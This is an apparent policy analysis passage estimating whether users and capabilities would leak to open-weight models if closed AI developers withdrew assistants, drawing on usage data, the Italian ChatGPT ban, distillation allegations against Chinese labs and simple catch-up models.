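| 9–15 (Fable 5 released and suspended) | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 2.9% | 8.7% | 0% | 67.6% |
| 16–22 (GLM-5.2 weights released) | 32 trillion | 17.7% | 4.3% | 7.7% | 4.7% | 62.5% |
| 23–29 | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 4.5% | 7.3% | 6.7% | 59.1% |

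The post concludes that Z.ai took most of the share Anthropic lost, but Z.ai's gain could have come from other companies. After the week of the suspension, Z.ai's share rose by 6.7 percentage points while Anthropic's fell by 3.1. The four other Chinese companies, which also mostly offer open-weight models, lost 8.5 points between them. MiniMax alone lost 4.3, though no government had suspended any of its models.

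The five Chinese companies, including Z.ai, had a combined 67.6% of the tokens in the week of the suspension and 65.8% two weeks later. Many people who were already using cheap Chinese models seem to have moved to a better one. This would fit Lisk's finding that OpenRouter's customers mostly switch from one open model to another, or from one closed model to another. OpenAI gained 1.6 points, about half as much as Anthropic lost.

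Anthropic's traffic also fell less than its share did. It was about 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before Fable 5 came out, 5.95 trillion in release week, and 5.63 trillion in the last week of June. So Anthropic handled over a fifth more tokens with Fable 5 suspended than before its launch.

The table seems to leave out Z.ai's older model, GLM-5.1, so Z.ai's share in early June wasn't zero. Daily figures in the same post put GLM-5.1 at about 63 billion tokens a day, or nearly 2% of OpenRouter's traffic. Counting both models, Z.ai grew by about 1.9 trillion tokens a week between the week of the suspension and the end of June. Anthropic's traffic fell by 0.3 trillion over the same period. Even if all of that traffic had moved to Z.ai, it would account for only a sixth of Z.ai's growth. If Anthropic would otherwise have kept its 20.7% share of a growing total, it lost about a trillion tokens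 a week, which is still only about half of Z.ai's growth.

The daily figures allow a cleaner test. From 13 to 15 June, Fable 5 was gone and GLM-5.2 had not yet reached OpenRouter. If losing Fable 5 had driven people to open models, some of them should have turned to GLM-5.1. Its traffic fell instead, to 42 billion tokens on Saturday, 36 billion on Sunday and 50 billion on Monday. On Tuesday, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, traffic to GLM-5.1 jumped to 231 billion. (This is odd in itself, since it was the older model. The post suggests that some software may have fallen back to GLM-5.1 automatically, or that people were trying out both.)

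People use AI less for work at weekends, and some users may have taken a few days to choose a replacement or chosen another company's model. Still, the timing suggests that Z.ai grew because it had released a good model, and that it would have grown a lot even without the suspension.

The percentages are rough. The eight companies in the post account for almost all tokens in the first two weeks but only 95% in the last, so companies it doesn't list must have gained nearly five points. If all of those points went to open-weight models, the open-weight share rose by about three points instead of falling by two. The figures also end before Fable 5 returned, so they don't show whether anyone who had moved to GLM-5.2 went back.

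The OpenRouter data also can't show who left for a direct subscription or who stopped using AI. But switching models is easy on OpenRouter, so if Fable 5's users there mostly stayed with closed models, people with a monthly subscription and a familiar app had even less reason to move to open ones.

### What programmers used instead

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 programmers who used Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, can add a line to a programmer's work crediting the Claude model involved. Hua collected these lines from pull requests (proposed software changes) on GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

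While Fable 5 was available, 82% of the group's labelled pull requests named it. During the suspension, fewer than 1% did, and 75% named Opus 4.8. So most of the switching Hua could see was to another closed model from the same company, used in the same program.

Hua's labelled data covered little of the group's work. Only about 7% of the group's pull requests had a Claude label during the suspension, and a programmer who switched to GLM-5.2 would have disappeared from the labelled data. One small sign that this was uncommon is that the labelled share was the same during the suspension as before Anthropic released Fable 5. If many programmers had abandoned Claude, the share should have fallen below its earlier level.

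During the suspension, the group opened 5.0 pull requests per person per day, close to the 4.8 before Fable 5 came out and the 5.2 after it returned. Hua also measured how often projects accepted the changes within a week, comparing the group with 8,908 programmers who had stayed on Opus 4.8. Having Fable 5 raised the acceptance rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 4.3. On SWE-Bench Pro, a standard programming benchmark, Fable 5 had beaten Opus 4.8 by 11 points.

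Hua suspects that programmers were mostly giving the AI tasks that Opus 4.8 could already do. That would support the view that a weaker open model would be good enough. But the measure isn't very sensitive, because in a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, the people who wrote them had merged 95%, usually without anyone else's approval. The result is decent evidence that people kept producing code, but much weaker evidence that the code was as good or took no longer to write.

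When Fable 5 returned, its former users were slow to go back to it. In the first two weeks of July, 27% of the group's labelled pull requests named it. The true share was probably higher, because a third of the labels in that period credited Claude without a specific model, mostly because of one programmer's custom footer. Without those labels, the share was about 41%, half of what it had been in June. Perhaps people had found Opus 4.8 good enough. But the filter and the usage limit also gave them reasons to stay away, and Anthropic had released another model, Sonnet 5, on 30 June.

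People who fell back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 chose it because it was slightly better than the open model GLM-5.2 and already installed. If Opus 4.8 had also been unavailable, many of them would probably have tried GLM-5.2. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports a test of producing spreadsheets, presentations and memos in which Fable 5 scored 1,587 Elo points, Opus 4.8 scored 1,356 and GLM-5.2 scored 1,266. By the usual formula, Fable 5 would beat Opus 4.8 in about 79% of comparisons, and Opus 4.8 would beat GLM-5.2 in about 63%. On this test, then, these users lost more quality by moving from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 than they would have lost by moving from Opus 4.8 to GLM-5.2.

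### Italy without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered ChatGPT blocked in the country over privacy concerns. Italians regained access about four weeks later. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared the GitHub activity of programmers in Italy with that of programmers in Austria, France and Spain, using data on more than 36,000 people from the four working days before the ban and the first four after it.

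Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italy's ChatGPT ban had no significant effect on output overall, though Italians closed fewer issues (the bug reports and to-do items attached to a project). But people with newer accounts, whom the study treats as less experienced, became more productive, and were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT's mistakes may have been slowing beginners down, since beginners are worse at spotting them, but they acknowledge that ChatGPT may just have been a distraction.

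*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the first version of the paper, reported a much more dramatic result, that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50%. That figure covered only finished software versions published over two working days by people who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Broader measures of output showed no significant change even on those two days. The 2024 paper uses a larger sample and replaces the 2023 version.

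Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on OpenAI's technology, so their steady output doesn't mean they managed well without AI. Kreitmeir and Raschky also list Claude and Google's Bard as alternatives, although Google had opened Bard only in the United States and Britain at that point.

Many people also tried to regain access to ChatGPT. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 0-to-100 scale. Over the whole week, they were 21 points higher on average. Use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-block entrances to an anonymous network, rose by about 9%. These figures don't show how many people got through, because Google's scale is relative and most people who search for a VPN don't use Tor.

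A restriction agreement would close this route if every developer joined, because ChatGPT would be unavailable in every country. If one closed developer abroad refused to sign, though, Italians' behaviour suggests that people would make an effort to reach its product. Some of the lost use would then move to that developer instead of to open models, so the agreement's effect would also depend on which developers stayed out.

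The Italian ban provides little evidence about open models, because Kreitmeir and Raschky didn't measure use of them and no downloadable model in April 2023 was nearly as good as ChatGPT. Someone who lost ChatGPT today could switch to a far better downloadable model than any available then.

### Image generators and companions

The history of image generators gives a better idea of what happens when an open model is good enough. In April 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI put most people on a waiting list and banned sexual, violent and political images. In August, Stability AI published the weights of a rival, Stable Diffusion, that ran on an ordinary gaming graphics card. Users could remove its content filter with a small change to the code.

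Stable Diffusion quickly became popular, and people soon used it to make the kinds of images that OpenAI refused to make. OpenAI hadn't withdrawn anything, so this was not a clear case of leakage. Many of Stable Diffusion's users had never had access to DALL-E 2, and some would have been happy with Midjourney, a closed-weight competitor already available to the public. There is no good way to tell how many of Stable Diffusion's users would otherwise have used DALL-E 2.

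OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2 about five weeks after Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, and said that more than 1.5 million people were using its model. So a free open model of similar quality didn't stop a closed one from attracting many users. The open release may have made OpenAI less cautious, although OpenAI had been gradually letting people in since before Stable Diffusion came out.

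Companion apps are closer to what a restriction agreement is about, because their purpose is to understand and respond to a person. In February 2023, the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play from its AI companions, shortly after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop using Italians' data. Some users said it felt like losing a partner. In March, the company restored the old behaviour for people who had signed up before February. In late 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters.

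Nobody seems to have published a count of where either group went. The Replika episode suggests that a better model might be a poor replacement for someone attached to a particular companion. Many users wanted the old one back, and its developer could still restore it. Teenagers who lost Character.AI could have lied about their age, moved to another app, or found something else to do. Those who moved to another app would be hard to classify even with good data, because it might run on an open-weight model without their knowing.

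### From one missing product to all of them

None of these cases removed every closed assistant at once, and this makes a large difference to what they can say about leakage. Suppose that when one closed product disappears, a share o of its use moves to open models, a share c moves to other closed products, and a share n stops altogether. These add up to 1. Now suppose that the other closed products disappear too. People who had picked an open model while closed ones were available would presumably still pick it, and people who had given up would still do without. Everyone else has to choose again. Leakage must therefore lie somewhere between

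o and o + c

The lower end applies if everyone who has to choose again gives up, and the upper end if they all move to open models.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that when one closed product is withdrawn, 5% of its use moves to open models, 90% moves to other closed products, and 5% stops. If all closed products were withdrawn, the 90% would also have to move to open models or stop, so leakage to open models could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. It would be 50% if the 90% split evenly, as the other 10% did. Using the original 5% as an estimate of leakage could therefore understate it by a factor of up to 19.

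The Fable 5 suspension closely resembles this example. Most of the visible switching was to Opus 4.8, some may have been to OpenAI, and only a modest amount can have been to GLM-5.2. This isn't evidence that people don't want open models, because other closed models were still available. For the same reason, each of these cases understates how much use would move to open models under an agreement. Each also understates how many people would stop using assistants, but probably by less. People who looked for another assistant after losing the first one have shown that they want one, and more of them would presumably settle for an open model than stop.

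For programmers, leakage is probably near the top of the range. The programmers Hua studied worked as much as before, which suggests that few of them gave up on AI when they lost their favourite model. However, most of their work was not labelled to show whether AI was involved. There is no comparable evidence for people who use an assistant for recipes or company.

The Fable 5 case could also understate or overstate how many users would switch under an agreement. Anthropic said from the first evening that it was working to restore access, and few people will set up a new tool for what might be a short interruption. A permanent withdrawal would give them more reason to switch. But GLM-5.2 was new, cheap and in the news, so it attracted people who would have tried it anyway. An agreement might take effect when the best open model was old and getting little attention.

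A deliberate experiment could provide better evidence than any of these accidents. Economists have paid people to deactivate Facebook for several weeks and recorded what they did with the time. Researchers could pay a few thousand ordinary users to give up every closed assistant for a month, offer them no help finding a replacement, and count how many were using an open model by the end.

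## Whether open models would keep improving if closed developers withdrew

That experiment would measure demand for the open models available at the time. In the longer run, leakage also depends on whether open models keep improving. Closed developers have helped them improve, often unwillingly.

### A fixed floor and a moving one

The models that anyone can already download set a minimum level of capability that will remain available whatever companies agree, because open weights have "no undo button" (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, will still be around in 2030 and will be about as capable as it is today. By then, people will probably run it more cheaply and fine-tune it for particular jobs. Its knowledge will be dated, so it will have to look up anything that happened after its training.

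The moving floor is the best open model at any future date. It rises only if someone trains a better model without closed assistants to learn from and publishes the weights. If it stopped rising, the fixed floor would still be high enough for most everyday requests. The halt would matter more for programming and other uses that keep getting harder, and for any dangerous abilities that assistants don't have yet.

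### What open developers get from closed ones

Cloutier and colleagues describe progress as a cycle. A closed developer makes a research advance, builds it into a model and jumps ahead. Others work out what it did, copy it and catch up, until the next advance.

Some of this requires no access to the closed model. A company will spend more on an approach once a rival has shown that it works. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less training compute. Published descriptions also help, even when they are incomplete. A small academic team came close to reproducing the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release.

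Closed products also show what customers will pay for. Once Anthropic was earning billions from programming agents, other developers, and the investors backing open ones, could see that such agents were worth building.

Closed developers even subsidise some of their followers' training material. Models now learn many skills in training environments, simulated settings that score their attempts at a task. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, says the leading American companies pay "astronomical sums" for new environments, and followers, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount.

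Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is the most direct form of help. Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that this mostly happens in the middle of training, after the model has learned from a huge amount of ordinary text. The copied answers give the model a first idea of how to reason through a problem. They can't replace the model's own attempts at tasks during the reinforcement learning that follows, when training strengthens whatever worked.

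### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use anywhere. It said it had traced the accounts through IP addresses and request metadata, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

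The September report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), named seven Chinese companies and gave much larger numbers for some of them.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
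| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

The other two were SenseTime, which allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax, which allegedly ran its own reselling service through a shell company. Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own, and that Moonshot had done this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If so, some people who thought they were using an open model were using a closed one.

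American officials and OpenAI have made similar accusations. Three US security agencies issued an advisory alleging systematic extraction and said its scale since 2024 made it a critical part of China's industrial policy on AI, according to CyberScoop. Ruberry (2026) reported on 30 September that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*).

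China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation about Kimi K3 and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, in a statement CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In September the ministry called the American advisory groundless and a double standard, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Beijing has also accused American companies of training on Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes independent researchers who defended Moonshot. Several pointed to a lack of evidence, and some credited the model's technical innovations.

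Outsiders can't verify Anthropic's counts, and Anthropic has campaigned for tighter controls on chips and distillation. But its accusations are detailed, and the ministry has denied them only in general terms. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a policy research centre at Georgetown University, told the US Senate in April that there was "strong evidence" of Chinese companies distilling American models. So large-scale copying very probably happened. How much it helped is much less clear, because the counts only measure how hard the companies tried.

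### How much the copying helps

The cleanest measurements use small models. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment with a three-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. The model solved 3% of a set of school maths problems after training on questions and final answers alone, and 52–55% after training on worked solutions from GPT, Claude or Gemini. On harder competition problems, its score rose only from 11% to between 12% and 16%. Worked solutions seem to help a weak model much more with problems nearly within its reach than with hard ones. Kimi K3 is almost a thousand times larger, so these percentages are weak evidence about it.

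Epoch AI tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves. DeepSeek had trained small Qwen models on answers from its own R1. Matching their scores without R1's help would have taken several times more pre-training compute for graduate-level science and at least hundreds of times more for competition maths. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that across broad sets of tests distillation reduces the compute a developer needs several-fold, but less than ten-fold. It also warns that distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use.

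No one seems to have measured the effect of distillation in months of lag. Interconnects AI's February essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests this would be hard to do. It estimates that the exchanges Anthropic had just disclosed contained 150–400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. That was enough to improve the later stages of training noticeably, but the essay does not treat distillation as a crucial factor and calls DeepSeek's share negligible.

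The September figures weaken that judgement. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges had become 12 million in a fortnight. On the same assumption about length, Alibaba's exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. That is at least 75 times the 20 billion tokens in the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, a fully open American model. Much of that text may be repetitive or useless, but a company that opens thousands of accounts to get it presumably thinks it is useful.

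Lambert, who helped to build Olmo 3 and is a prominent advocate of open models, argued in August that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, was becoming less important because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final ability. He also thought that Fable 5 had come out too late to affect Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. The best teacher model is often an unexpected, smaller one, and it may well be open. Thinking Machines, an American company, used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

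Anthropic made a stronger claim in February, saying that the Chinese companies' advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, considered it unlikely that distillation was the main reason Chinese developers could follow so quickly. Beren (2026) strongly disagrees that their progress would stop or slow substantially without it. These positions are compatible if distillation helps a lot but other factors help more.

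A restriction agreement would probably largely cut off the supply of new transcripts if every closed developer joined. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the public can't use. But one holdout could keep the supply going. Z.ai gave up on copying Fable 5's hacking skills after running into that model's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and a model from another American company. Transcripts that developers have already saved would also remain usable, although they could only pass on the abilities of the models that produced them.

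### What open developers do for themselves

Open developers are short of compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Yet those two companies spent most of their compute budgets on experiments and much less on final training runs. They would probably not need so many experiments if they could simply copy closed developers' work.

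Some of the research has clearly paid off. Moonshot says that changes to Kimi K3's design and training made its training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. DeepSeek has published techniques that many others use. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, thinks that Chinese developers benefit a lot from building on each other's published work. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, aiproem reports an account that goes further, in which DeepSeek supplies a strong base model that the other companies then finish in their own ways. Chinese developers can learn from each other like this without closed American models, but they may depend heavily on DeepSeek.

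Epoch doubts that open developers could lead, because the biggest advances, such as reasoning models, have mostly come from companies with a lot of compute. Open developers also face American export controls on chips. A restriction agreement might make compute a little easier for them to get. If OpenAI's restricted systems didn't fill the data centres that now run ChatGPT, an open developer might be able to rent some of the capacity.

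Money looks less scarce. Gordon (2026) reports that Moonshot raised $2 billion in May at a valuation of more than $20 billion, with Alibaba and Tencent among its backers. That was roughly a hundred times its annual recurring revenue of a little over $200 million, so investors must have expected revenue to grow enormously. An agreement that removed ChatGPT and Claude would presumably encourage them, unless they feared that governments would restrict Moonshot next.

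### A simple model of catching up

All of this can go into a small model, which is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose that the frontier rises by one unit of capability a month. Open models gain *a* units a month from their developers' own work. They gain another *k* units for every unit by which they trail the frontier, because a larger gap leaves more to copy. If F is the frontier's level and O is the open models' level, then each month O rises by

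a + k(F − O)

The gap is steady when open models also gain one unit a month. Setting it at four units, to match the four-month average lag that Epoch AI measured early in 2026, gives a + 4k = 1, or

k = (1 − a)/4

Now suppose that the frontier freezes. Open models at first keep improving as fast as before, since the gap is still four units. As it closes, there is less left to copy and they slow down. After t months the gap is (4 + a/k)e^(−kt) − a/k, which reaches zero at

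t = ln(1/a)/k

From then on, open models improve only at their own rate *a*.

| Own rate *a* | Months to reach the frozen frontier | Position after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 15.6 units above it |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 9.2 units above it |
| 0.1 | 10.2 | 1.4 units above it |
| 0 | never | very slightly below it |

Without a freeze, open models would be 20 units above today's frontier after two years, whatever the value of *a*. So the freeze roughly halves the floor's rise when *a* is 0.5, and when *a* is 0 the floor stops rising at the level the closed developers had reached.

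All four rows fit a steady lag of four months, so the size of the lag doesn't show whether open developers depend on closed ones. The first few months after an agreement wouldn't show this either, because open models would be catching up in every case.

How quickly open models catch up after a closed developer makes a sudden jump would be better evidence. In this model, half of the extra gap should close within ln(2)/k months, which is 2.8 months if *a* is 0 and 5.5 months if *a* is 0.5, so open models catch up faster after a jump when they depend more on copying. Cloutier and colleagues found that catch-up times have roughly halved with each new era, but that could reflect either faster copying or better research, and three eras are too few to tell which.

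The model may also be wrong about what happens when the copying ends. It assumes that help from closed developers adds speed every month, so losing it slows open models permanently. If distillation reduces the compute needed for each training run, losing it causes a single delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that distillation lets a developer manage with a third of the compute, and that its compute doubles every year. Without distillation, it needs three times as much compute to match its last model, which takes 19 months to acquire. After that, it improves as fast as before. If its methods also become twice as efficient each year, the delay is under ten months. Interconnected predicts a similar outcome, with a temporary setback for some Chinese developers that is worse for independent ones than for big technology companies with their own data.

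A value of *a* between about 0.3 and 0.7 seems plausible, given how much of their own research open developers do. This range is a judgement, since nobody has measured *a*. It would put the floor 5 to 13 units above today's frontier after two years, rather than the 20 expected otherwise, so progress would slow but be far from stopping.

### Closed developers would still be teaching

Under a restriction agreement, closed developers would still advance the frontier in some areas, because they would keep improving restricted systems for programming, mathematics and science. Those are largely the skills that open developers have been trying to copy. Anthropic lists the main targets as agent tasks, tool use, coding, data analysis and logical reasoning. If restricted systems were on sale, an open developer could keep copying most of the skills it seems to have wanted from Claude.

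Training on a restricted system's answers might also improve an open developer's assistants. Anthropic says its research shows that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can improve even in subjects those answers hardly mention, because it learns to reason better in general. An open developer's model could then learn to reason from a restricted system and learn to understand people from ordinary human writing. However, Anthropic gives no figures, and lessons in debugging seem unlikely to teach a model to comfort someone. For that, open developers would need conversations with their own users, and they would have plenty of these if ChatGPT's former users moved to them.

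Open developers could also use restricted systems for their engineering. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments and to research new model designs. An AI built only for engineering should be at least as good at such work, and developers wouldn't have to tell it what the finished model was for. Even if closed developers kept these systems to themselves, their methods would spread as researchers changed jobs or published papers. A way to make reinforcement learning cheaper for a system that designs turbines would work just as well for an assistant.

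So *a* and *k* would differ between skills. Open models would still have an advancing frontier to follow in technical work, but they would depend mostly on their own developers to improve at dealing with people.

### Why companies publish weights, and whether they would go on

All this assumes someone would still publish the results. Lambert lists several reasons for supporting open models, including scientific progress, a dislike of concentrated power, and a business strategy known as commoditising the complement. A company that sells something people use alongside AI models, such as chips, gains if the models are free. For the smaller Chinese developers, an open release also brings attention and lets other companies supply the servers.

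These reasons can change quickly. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, publicly argued for open models in July 2024. Meta later reportedly discussed dropping its largest open model, Llama 4 Behemoth, in favour of a closed one, and by April 2026 its next generation was expected to be closed as well. News then came that Meta planned to offer open versions "eventually", and by October it had released Muse Spark Open. Baidu moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek's success with R1. Alibaba, which built much of its reputation on its open Qwen models, has recently shown signs of keeping more models closed.

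Z.ai tightened its licence terms between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, while Google loosened its own with Gemma 4. MiniMax M3's licence has a $20 million revenue condition, like those of Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open. Such conditions suggest some developers want the publicity of an open release without giving up income from big customers.

A restriction agreement would give open developers more reason to keep new models closed and sell them. In the earlier pricing example, suppose the best closed assistant has quality 1, the best open one has 0.8, and an open developer has just trained a model of quality 0.85. If the developer keeps this model closed and sells it in competition with the better closed assistant, it earns about 0.003. If that assistant is withdrawn, the developer earns 0.0125, more than four times as much. The actual increase would probably be larger, because several closed developers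 now compete with each other, which further reduces what the open developer could earn by selling today.

If the leading open developers closed their models for this reason, openly available models would stop improving, but commercial assistants would continue to improve, and former ChatGPT customers would pay a company such as Moonshot instead. That company could later withdraw its assistant or be persuaded to sign the agreement, whereas no developer can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

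However, one good developer would be enough to keep open models improving. A company that is behind has little to sell and a lot to gain from being noticed, so the runner-up might well release its models even if the leader withheld its own. Chip makers would still want free models to exist. The Chinese government, which has encouraged other countries to adopt open-source AI, might not want its companies to stop releasing models. And some developers never expected to make money from their models. Olmo 3 used donated cloud credits and millions of hours on a US government supercomputer to generate its training data. If only developers like this were still publishing, open models would improve about as fast as grants allowed.

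## How large a lag would make restraint matter

An agreement's purpose determines how far behind open models need to be. A four-month lag could be long enough for one purpose but too short for another. A company that simply doesn't want to supply assistants needs no lag.

### Delaying a dangerous capability

Suppose closed developers are on course to release a dangerously persuasive assistant in January 2028, and open developers would match it in May. If the closed developers agree not to build it, the public gets it in May instead of January. An agreement that lapses that May achieves as much as one that lasts 30 years, because by then anyone can download an equivalent. If open models keep improving at their usual pace, the agreement therefore delays public access by at most about the lag between closed and open models, which is four months in this example.

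If open developers rely partly on closed ones, as in the earlier catch-up model with *a* at 0.5, a capability that closed developers would have reached in a year arrives about a year and a half late instead of four months late. But people who raise the objection from open-weight models assume that open developers depend on closed ones much less than this.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner explains why long delays are hard to get. She is writing about terrorists and hackers, but her reasoning also applies to agreements to forgo general-purpose assistants. Some policies target the frontier, whichever models are the most capable at the time. Those models need enormous computing clusters, so a government can keep track of the few companies that build them. Other policies target a fixed capability, such as keeping everyone from getting a model that could help a novice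 attack the power grid. The first model to reach that level may be extremely expensive, but later ones cost much less. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon requires less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains a little.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how AI capabilities spread as a dollar buys more computation each year and better algorithms get more out of it. One result, which the paper calls the access effect, is that more and more developers can afford a given level of performance. In the paper's example, a company with a huge budget is the first to reach "Capability X". Later a company with a moderate budget can train a model that has it, and eventually an individual can. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy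 on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

By their figures, the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and the computation needed for a fixed accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. As a rough estimate, these trends together make a fixed level of performance about 3.6 times cheaper each year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would reach the same performance almost two years after the leader, and one with a hundredth would take over three and a half years.

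Open developers have done much better than that, since the best open models are only months behind despite much smaller budgets. Copying probably explains some of the difference, and algorithms for language models may have improved faster than those for recognising images.

Toner argues that if a capability is going to spread anyway, people should concentrate on using the time before it does, which she calls an adaptation buffer. The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee what AI will soon be able to do and ends when the capability is widely available. Her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and helping infrastructure operators rework their security. Better forecasting would start the buffer earlier, and modest delays to open releases would end it later.

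A restriction agreement can only move the end of the buffer. Suppose people foresee the persuasive assistant a year before closed developers could build it, and the lag is four months. Society then has 12 months to prepare without the agreement and 16 with it. The agreement makes the difference only if preparations take between 12 and 16 months, because shorter ones would be finished without it and longer ones would be unfinished even with it. If every preparation time up to three years is equally likely, a four-month lag has a one in nine chance of making this difference, and a one-year lag has a one in three chance.

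This slightly understates the value of short delays, because preparation is rarely all or nothing. A bank that has trained half its staff to recognise a manipulative AI is better off than one that has trained nobody. But many of Toner's suggestions would take years, and getting courts, schools and election officials ready for assistants that are unusually good at changing people's minds presumably would too. A reasonable guess is that preparation would take one to three years, so without much advance warning the lag would have to be about that long. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the general gap at four to eight months. In cybersecurity, AISI treats the lag as preparation time for defenders and calls it a short window.

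The lag for a particular capability could differ from the average, though. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match the jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026, and Kimi K3 was still well behind on hacking when it came out in July. If persuasion improved in similar jumps, the agreement might gain more than four months.

Restraint might also leave people less prepared. Today a new capability usually appears in a closed model first, so people can study it for a few months while its developer can still restrict or withdraw it. If closed developers never build a persuasive assistant, the first one that outsiders can examine will be an open-weight model that nobody can recall. An agreement not to build such assistants would presumably also forbid closed developers from building one privately as a warning.

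### How long each user waits

The lag between models can differ from the time people need to replace a closed assistant. A programmer with an account at a hosting company could do it in minutes, while a hospital might need a year of paperwork.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models such differences. The paper is about a developer deciding whether to publish the weights of a model useful for both attack and defence, but much of the mathematics also fits people who lose an assistant. Each of them finds an adequate substitute at a random time. If λ is the yearly rate of finding one, the average wait is 1/λ years. For someone with several routes, such as a foreign release, a reseller or stolen weights, λ is the sum of the rates for each route, so the average wait is shorter.

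Withholding a model delays only those who lack other routes to its capabilities. In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers wait 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders wait 1.43 years, so withholding the model delays defenders longer.

The model also gives a way to add up the waiting. Commey discounts the future at a rate ρ, so that a year without an assistant counts for less if it is further away. One reason to do this is that the agreement might collapse, or something else might make it irrelevant. All of future time then adds up to 1/ρ years. Commey shows that the discounted time with a substitute is λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)) on average. Subtracting one from the other gives the discounted time without a substitute:

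1/ρ − λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)) = 1/(λ + ρ)

With ρ at 0.05, a permanent agreement that nobody could get around would give 20 years. An average wait of four months (λ = 3) gives about 0.33 years, less than 2% of that, and an average wait of three years (λ = 1/3) gives about 2.6 years, or 13%.

These shares depend heavily on the discount rate. At Commey's illustrative rate of 35%, the four-month wait achieves 10% of the maximum and the three-year wait achieves 51%. Someone who expects the next few years to be decisive should therefore value a long lag much more than someone thinking about the whole century. The randomness of the wait matters much less. If everyone waited exactly three years, the result at the 5% rate would be 2.8 years instead of 2.6.

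The agreement may delay cautious users longer than the people its supporters had in mind. Someone who uses an assistant to run romance scams has a strong reason to replace it quickly and won't worry about the replacement's licence. Suppose scammers wait a month on average and cautious employers wait a year. Three months after the withdrawal, 5% of the scammers and 78% of the employers would still be without an assistant.

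Commey doesn't conclude that developers should publish everything, because easy access also helps casual wrongdoers who would never have looked for another route. Each of the four release policies in the paper is best under some assumptions. Commey's model treats everyone's wait as independent, but one good open release could end the wait for millions of people on the same day.

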